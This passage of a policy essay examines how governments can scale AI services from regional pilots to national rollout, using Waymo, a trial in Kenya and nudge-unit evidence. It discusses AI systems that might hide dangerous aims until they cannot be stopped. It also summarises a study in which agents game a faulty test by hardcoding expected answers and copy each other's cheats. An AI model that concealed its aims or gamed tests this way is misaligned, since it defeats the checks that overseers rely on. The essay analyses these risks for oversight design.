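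Suppose again that there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous. If a dangerous system had a 5 percent chance each week of revealing that it was dangerous, a year without warning signs would reduce that 10 percent to below 1 percent. If it would instead hide the danger until nobody could stop it, the figure would stay at 10 percent. Officials would see the same clean record in both cases and would probably feel equally reassured.

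A fair objection is that the scenario's conclusion depends on AI systems being able to hide their aims for years, across many copies, without a revealing mistake. Anyone who accepts that assumption can dismiss any good record, so no amount of safe operation could justify expansion. Most known AI failures have been much more obvious. The faults in Waymo's software showed up on public roads, sometimes on video, and a benefits agent that miscalculates payments has no reason to hide it.

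The objection is convincing for ordinary faults, and a sponsor should treat a clean record as evidence against them. It is less convincing for systems that can tell when somebody is watching. Even in the story, though, the early tests find signs of trouble, and OpenBrain's leaders carry on because they would lose their lead if they stopped. A government hosting such a zone could limit in advance how much machinery and how many essential services the systems control, and keep to that limit however many weeks pass without incident.

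## Expanding from the pilot to the country

Even if the pilot region is typical and the results are counted honestly, the benefits agent's success there doesn't guarantee that it will do as well in the whole country. Going from 1 million users to 50 million changes the conditions the service works in. Different people run it, and it may be hard to find enough staff as good as those who made the pilot work. Prices and habits adjust, and users and AI systems affect one another in ways that couldn't happen in a small pilot.

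### Luck and circumstances

Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, sort the threats to a promising result into three groups. The result may have been partly luck, the people in the trial may have been unlike the wider population, or circumstances may change as the programme grows. Choosing a typical region for the pilot addresses the second threat, but the expansion can still fail because of the other two.

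To guard against luck, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest enacting a policy only when the evidence makes it at least 95 percent likely that the policy works. One good pilot seldom gets that far. Suppose that one in five new services of this kind is a real improvement, that a pilot detects a real improvement 80 percent of the time, and that it wrongly finds one 5 percent of the time. After one success, the chance that the service is an improvement is

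0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%.

A second, independent success would raise it to about 98 percent.

Luck distorts results more when a government runs several pilots and picks the best one. If it tries five equally good agents in five regions, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, the highest estimate will be 2.3 points too high on average. The government should test the winning agent again before relying on that estimate.

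Circumstances can change when a programme expands, as they did in American schools. After a promising experiment with smaller classes in Tennessee, California cut class sizes across the whole state. It had to hire so many teachers that a larger share had neither experience nor full certification, which took away part of the benefit. Tennessee gave its poorest districts money to reduce class sizes, but the average class shrank only from 26 pupils to 25, and test scores did not rise. Expansion can also help, as when a programme for improving pupils' behaviour became cheaper per school as states trained their own coaches, so Al-Ubaydli and colleagues want evaluators to track costs as well as benefits.

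Software avoids part of the staffing problem, because the fiftieth copy of a model works as well as the first, but experienced people to supervise it are harder to find. If 20 experienced pharmacists check the agent's difficult renewals in the pilot region, a national service fifty times the size needs 1,000, and the last few hundred will probably be less experienced.

Other regions can also absorb a pilot's side effects. Suppose the agent recommends scans more readily than doctors do and refers an extra 5,000 residents a year. The region can send the overflow to hospitals in neighboring regions. After a national launch, there would be 250,000 extra scans and no hospitals with spare capacity to take them, so urgent patients would wait longer.

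### A charity and a government in Kenya

A trial in Kenya compared two organisations that ran the same programme. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. One group could hire an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract through World Vision, an international charity. Another could hire one on the same kind of contract through the Ministry of Education, and the third got no extra teacher. In principle, contract teachers had to perform well to keep their jobs.

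The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while Bold and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of the ministry's teachers from zero. The charity and the ministry ran the scheme in the same number of schools, so the number of schools cannot explain the gap.

Politics probably explains some of it. In October 2010, four months after the trial began, the ministry gave in to outside pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them at union wages, and in September 2011 they became permanent. The dispute did not formally cover the teachers in the trial, but it seems to have convinced those working for the ministry that their jobs did not depend on performance. The ministry also visited schools less often and paid its teachers later, but only late pay was associated with significantly smaller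 gains in test scores.

Bold and colleagues call these explanations tentative. The ministry's schools also happened to start with somewhat higher scores, so the estimate for them depends on whether the analysis adjusts for that difference. We can be more confident that the charity succeeded than that the ministry failed completely.

The national scheme also differed from the one tested in the pilot. The largest gain, 0.4 standard deviations, came from combining higher pay with training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teachers, though only 16 schools had both. The government did not adopt this combination. Its first national contracts were not renewable, so teachers could not earn a renewal through good work. But the charity could not have run the national scheme, because it worked in only a small fraction of the country's districts.

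If the supplier's best engineers sit in the pilot region's benefits offices, they are in the same position as World Vision. No supplier will send such a team to every office in the country. The sponsor could choose half the pilot offices by lottery and give them only the support that the national contract will provide. If those offices do much worse than the others, the government will know before the national launch that it has to buy more support or expect less from the agent.

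### What US nudge units found

A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials, involving 23 million people, from two of the largest American nudge units, teams that test such changes in government services. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in similar trials published in academic journals.

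DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of the gap, or about 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only striking results. Most of the remaining 2 points or so came from differences between the nudges themselves. The gap therefore doesn't show that nudges lose five-sixths of their effect at scale.

The earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), explains why journals published exaggerated effects. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each group, too few to detect an effect reliably unless it was at least 6.3 percentage points. Researchers wrote up and published a trial without a significant result only about one time in ten, so the published trials were mostly those that happened to find large effects. The nudge units typically had 10,000 people in each group and kept a record of every trial. Part of the gap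 between the two sets of results is a real effect of scale, because the academic trials used more face-to-face contact, while the units relied on letters and emails and reported more constraints on what they could do.

The study offers little evidence about programmes that change prices or make people compete, because nudges such as reminder letters do neither. It is more useful as a warning to a government that runs many AI pilots and publishes only the successful ones. It also suggests asking experienced practitioners for forecasts. The median forecaster expected the units' nudges to have an effect of 4 points, but people who ran nudges professionally expected 1.95. Before each expansion, the sponsor could ask experienced benefits staff for written predictions of the result.

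### How well one study predicts another

Honest trials can still disagree because programmes work differently in different places. Vivalt (2020) found in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* that development programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size, so Kenya was not an isolated case.

*Generalisability*, by Collins, reports the main figures from Vivalt's analysis of 15,024 estimates from 635 papers, covering 20 types of programme. In the median case, one study's result correctly predicted whether a similar programme elsewhere would have a positive or negative effect 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect was typically wrong by about 249 percent.

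Some programmes were much more predictable. In a 2019 presentation with slightly different estimates, Vivalt reported that a single study correctly predicted the direction of the effect at least 90 percent of the time when the effect was that of bed nets on malaria, conditional cash payments on school enrolment, or text-message reminders on attendance. For most effects of small loans and financial training, a single study did only slightly better than chance. The predictable effects follow from the programme in a few steps, so a pilot of the benefits agent should predict payment errors fairly well and household debt or residents' health much less well.

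The 61 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for an expansion within one country. Vivalt compared studies across countries and organisations, whereas the pilot region and the rest of the invented country share a government, a legal system and software.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Some failures spread through contact, so a pilot with fewer connections than the national service may miss them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied one such failure, reward hacking, in which AI agents cheat to pass an automatic check. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so a correct program could not pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

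Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Among agents who could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 percent of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, while the rest cheated 2 percent of the time. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test,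 cheating reached only 12 percent.

Contact mattered much more than team size. When the shared record was empty, none of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of the 159 in teams of 256 did.

The study does not show how often cheating starts or spreads in real deployments. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Each of the 20,111 agents was a separate session, about four-fifths of them used a single model, and no more than 256 ever worked together. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the network experiment's second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

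The finding still matters for how the copies of the benefits agent share information. Suppose that each year there is a 2 percent chance that the agents in a region find a harmful shortcut, such as approving claims without checking income, and that others copy it from the record of past cases. The pilot would then have a 98 percent chance of getting through a year without this happening, but across 50 regions the chance that it happens somewhere is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If each region keeps its own record, a shortcut would spread among the agents in an average of one region a year. If the whole country shares one record, a shortcut found in one region could spread to all 50. A sponsor who wants a national record should therefore first test a shared one in several regions.

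### Waymo's expansion under California's permits

California uses a sequence of permits to stage the expansion of self-driving cars. Under its April 2026 rules, the California DMV requires companies to test first with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy commercially. Companies must drive at least 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars. For heavy trucks, according to Covington, they must drive a total of a million miles, 200,000 of them in California. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, its software and the company's operations are safe.

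The mileage for ordinary cars provides very little evidence by itself, so most of the evidence has to come from the safety case. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, a car's true rate could still be as high as 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers.

A company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to charge fares. The commission says it began with free rides, under a 2018 decision, to learn before refining its rules. According to Streetsblog California's *California Readying Rules for Automated Vehicle Ride-Hailing* (2020), passengers had to give explicit consent, and a remote operator had to be in contact with each driverless car and its passengers during the ride.

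For paid driverless rides, a company needs a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan. The plan covers such matters as how riders find the right car and what the company does if someone threatens them. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates of Waymo's expansions:

| Area added | DMV approval | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | By December 2022 | 10 August 2023 |
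| Parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
| San José and more of the Peninsula | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 |
| More of northern and southern California | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 |

The pilot stage was sometimes brief. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* dates the announcement of Waymo's driverless pilot permit to 18 November 2022, and the company applied to charge fares less than four weeks later. Waymo had already run a public driverless service in Phoenix for two years, but it can't have learned much from the new permit by then.

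Each later expansion needed an amended DMV permit and a revised safety plan. The commission's staff could decide only whether the plan met the existing rules. In 2026 the San Diego transit agency warned that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks and argued that cities should have a say. Staff ruled these objections out of scope, partly because the commission had already refused to give cities a veto. The SFMTA and other San Francisco agencies had earlier complained in a filing that Waymo could start commercial service in the city with no limit on area, hours or fleet size. Waymo also had no duty to report how often its cars got in the way on the street.

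Some problems appeared only after the service had grown. When the power failed across much of San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections where the traffic lights were dark. Waymo later said that its cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for confirmation to a remote employee, and that too many requests arrived at once. This problem would not have appeared with a fleet of ten cars, because the remote staff could have answered every request. In May 2026 the commission's staff asked Waymo for more information about its procedures for such disruptions, and about how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars.

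Waymo treated freeways and airports as separate steps. Its employees began riding in driverless cars on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, nearly two years before the company offered freeway trips to the public. San Francisco's airport first allowed testing with a specialist behind the wheel, then employee rides, then public service. Despite the long freeway trial, the cars had trouble with closed construction lanes, which led to their removal from freeways in November 2026.

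Expansion onto ordinary streets has meanwhile become much faster. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported in late October that the company would add this area within a week, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Its cars were then still driving into closed freeway lanes. The expansion wasn't necessarily reckless, since a car can serve a new suburb without using a freeway. But a regulator should judge an expansion by what is new about it, because millions of miles on city streets are good evidence of how the cars will drive in another suburb but poor evidence of how they will handle freeway construction.

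### A ladder from 1 million people to 50 million

The invented country could expand the service in four steps. Each step should test something the earlier ones could not, because repeating a test mostly adds delay.

| People served | Main question | Evidence needed to continue | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million for a year | Does the agent make fewer serious errors than clerks and doctors did? | Audited error rates, compared with those from before the launch | The region's council or the independent panel |
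| 3 million for six months | Does it work when ordinary staff run it? | Acceptable error rates in two more regions, one of them remote, without the supplier's special team | The benefits regulator or the medical regulator |
| 10 million for six months | What happens when regions share records, specialists and fraudsters? | Fraud losses, hospital waiting times and a successful rehearsal of a halt in all ten regions | The national auditor |
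| 50 million | Is the service worth keeping? | A comparison of regions that started early with those that started late | Parliament, in a vote a year later |

The government should set the thresholds before each step begins. At 3 million people, for example, it might require the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of serious errors to fall below the clerks' old rate. The people who can refuse an expansion should not be those who promised the service would succeed. They should have to give their reasons by a fixed date, so that nobody can block the service by doing nothing.

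Larger steps also reveal rarer harms. A year with no cases among 1 million people cannot rule out a harm that would affect 150 people a year nationwide, but six months with no cases among 10 million people lower that figure to 30. And if a fault appears only when more than 5 million people use the service, expanding in steps would first expose 10 million people to it, while going straight from the pilot to the whole country would expose all 50 million.

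The last step could be spread over eight months, with five of the remaining 40 regions starting each month in an order chosen by lottery. Evaluators could then compare regions that have the service with regions still waiting for it. This follows Al-Ubaydli and colleagues' advice to measure a programme with a full-scale experiment where possible. The comparison still cannot measure effects that reach every region at once.

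If something goes wrong when the service covers 10 million people, the right response depends on the cause. If the cause is the shared record or a shortage of specialists, the service can return to 3 million people and continue. If the fault is in the model, all ten regions have it, and shrinking the service would reduce the number of people harmed but leave the fault in place.

### Lessons about the model and lessons about institutions

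The ladder takes two years to reach the national launch. If the supplier releases a new model every five months, it will have replaced the model four times by then. Much of what evaluators learned about the first model will be out of date, including its error rate, the drug combinations it misjudged and the tricks that fooled it.

They will also have learned which offices have missing records, how quickly hospitals report an injury, how many clerks a halt requires and whether anyone dares to order one. These facts have little to do with the model and will probably hold for years. Similarly, the Kenyan trial's test scores describe one group of teachers, but its finding that the ministry paid contract staff late would be useful for almost any scheme that relied on the same payroll. But institutions change too, and a region that makes an extra effort during the pilot, as many Chinese localities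 did, gives a misleading picture of other regions.

Evaluators can apply lessons from one model to its successors by turning every serious error into a test case. If the first model renewed a heart drug that it should have stopped, evaluators should test every later model on the same request before it handles real patients. These tests will catch repeated mistakes, but not new kinds of mistake.

Each new model also needs a short staged rollout. It could run alongside the old model in one region for a few weeks, then expand to ten regions and then to the rest, without repeating the two years spent on staffing and procedures. The government should rotate which region goes first so that the same residents aren't always the first to encounter faults. If the new model can do something the old one could not, such as negotiate with other firms' agents, the government should return to the stage that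 tests that ability.

### Delay and the pressure to skip steps

Delaying an expansion can hurt people. Waymo's figures imply about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles that its cars drive in place of human drivers. The CPUC took six and a half months to approve Waymo's latest expansion in California. If the wait postponed 10 million miles of driving, it may have allowed about 30 injury crashes, assuming that the cars would be as safe in the new areas and that every trip would replace one by a human driver. The CPUC received letters from 29 supporters, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organisations for blind people, who have more to gain than most from a car that needs no driver.

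The harm from delay is easy to overlook because nobody can name the people affected. Officials may lose their jobs over one death caused by a faulty service they approved, but they seldom hear from the people who would have benefited from a good service they delayed. A rollout with many stages also favours large suppliers, which can afford to wait two years for a national contract.

Companies that push for rapid expansion keep much of the gain and bear only part of the harm. *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* (Gunn, 2026) describes an accelerating race to scale. A company in such a race has reason to expand even when it would prefer to wait, because a rival may sign up the customers first. Governments face similar pressure. Kenya's government, for example, hired teachers nationwide before its own trial could show which contract worked.

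By a rough calculation, the middle steps, at 3 and 10 million people, are worth the wait only if a faulty national launch would do more than about $26 billion of harm, or a little over $500 per resident. Suppose a good service saves each person an hour a year, worth $20. Compared with going national straight after the pilot, the middle steps make people wait a total of 43.5 million person-years, which costs $870 million if the service is good. Suppose there is still a 5 percent chance, after a clean pilot, that the service has a serious fault. The expected cost of the wait is then 95 percent of $870 million, or about $827 million. The middle steps would catch a serious fault four times out of five, after it had done a fifth of the harm of a national launch. On average they therefore avoid 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2 percent, of that harm. Dividing $827 million by 3.2 percent gives the $26 billion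 threshold.

That is a lot for a service that handles forms, though not for one that also renews prescriptions. Halving the length of both steps would halve the threshold, if three months were long enough to find the fault. So the government should make each middle step only as long as it needs to answer that step's question, and should skip the step if it already has the answer. For example, if half the offices in the first region ran the agent without special help, the step at 3 million could be very brief.

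The step at 10 million is harder to skip, because no earlier step shows how regions affect one another when they share records and specialists. The supplier will want to skip this step more than any other, since the national contract is close by then. The government can weaken that incentive by paying the supplier a fixed amount for each step it completes, whether or not the service expands further.
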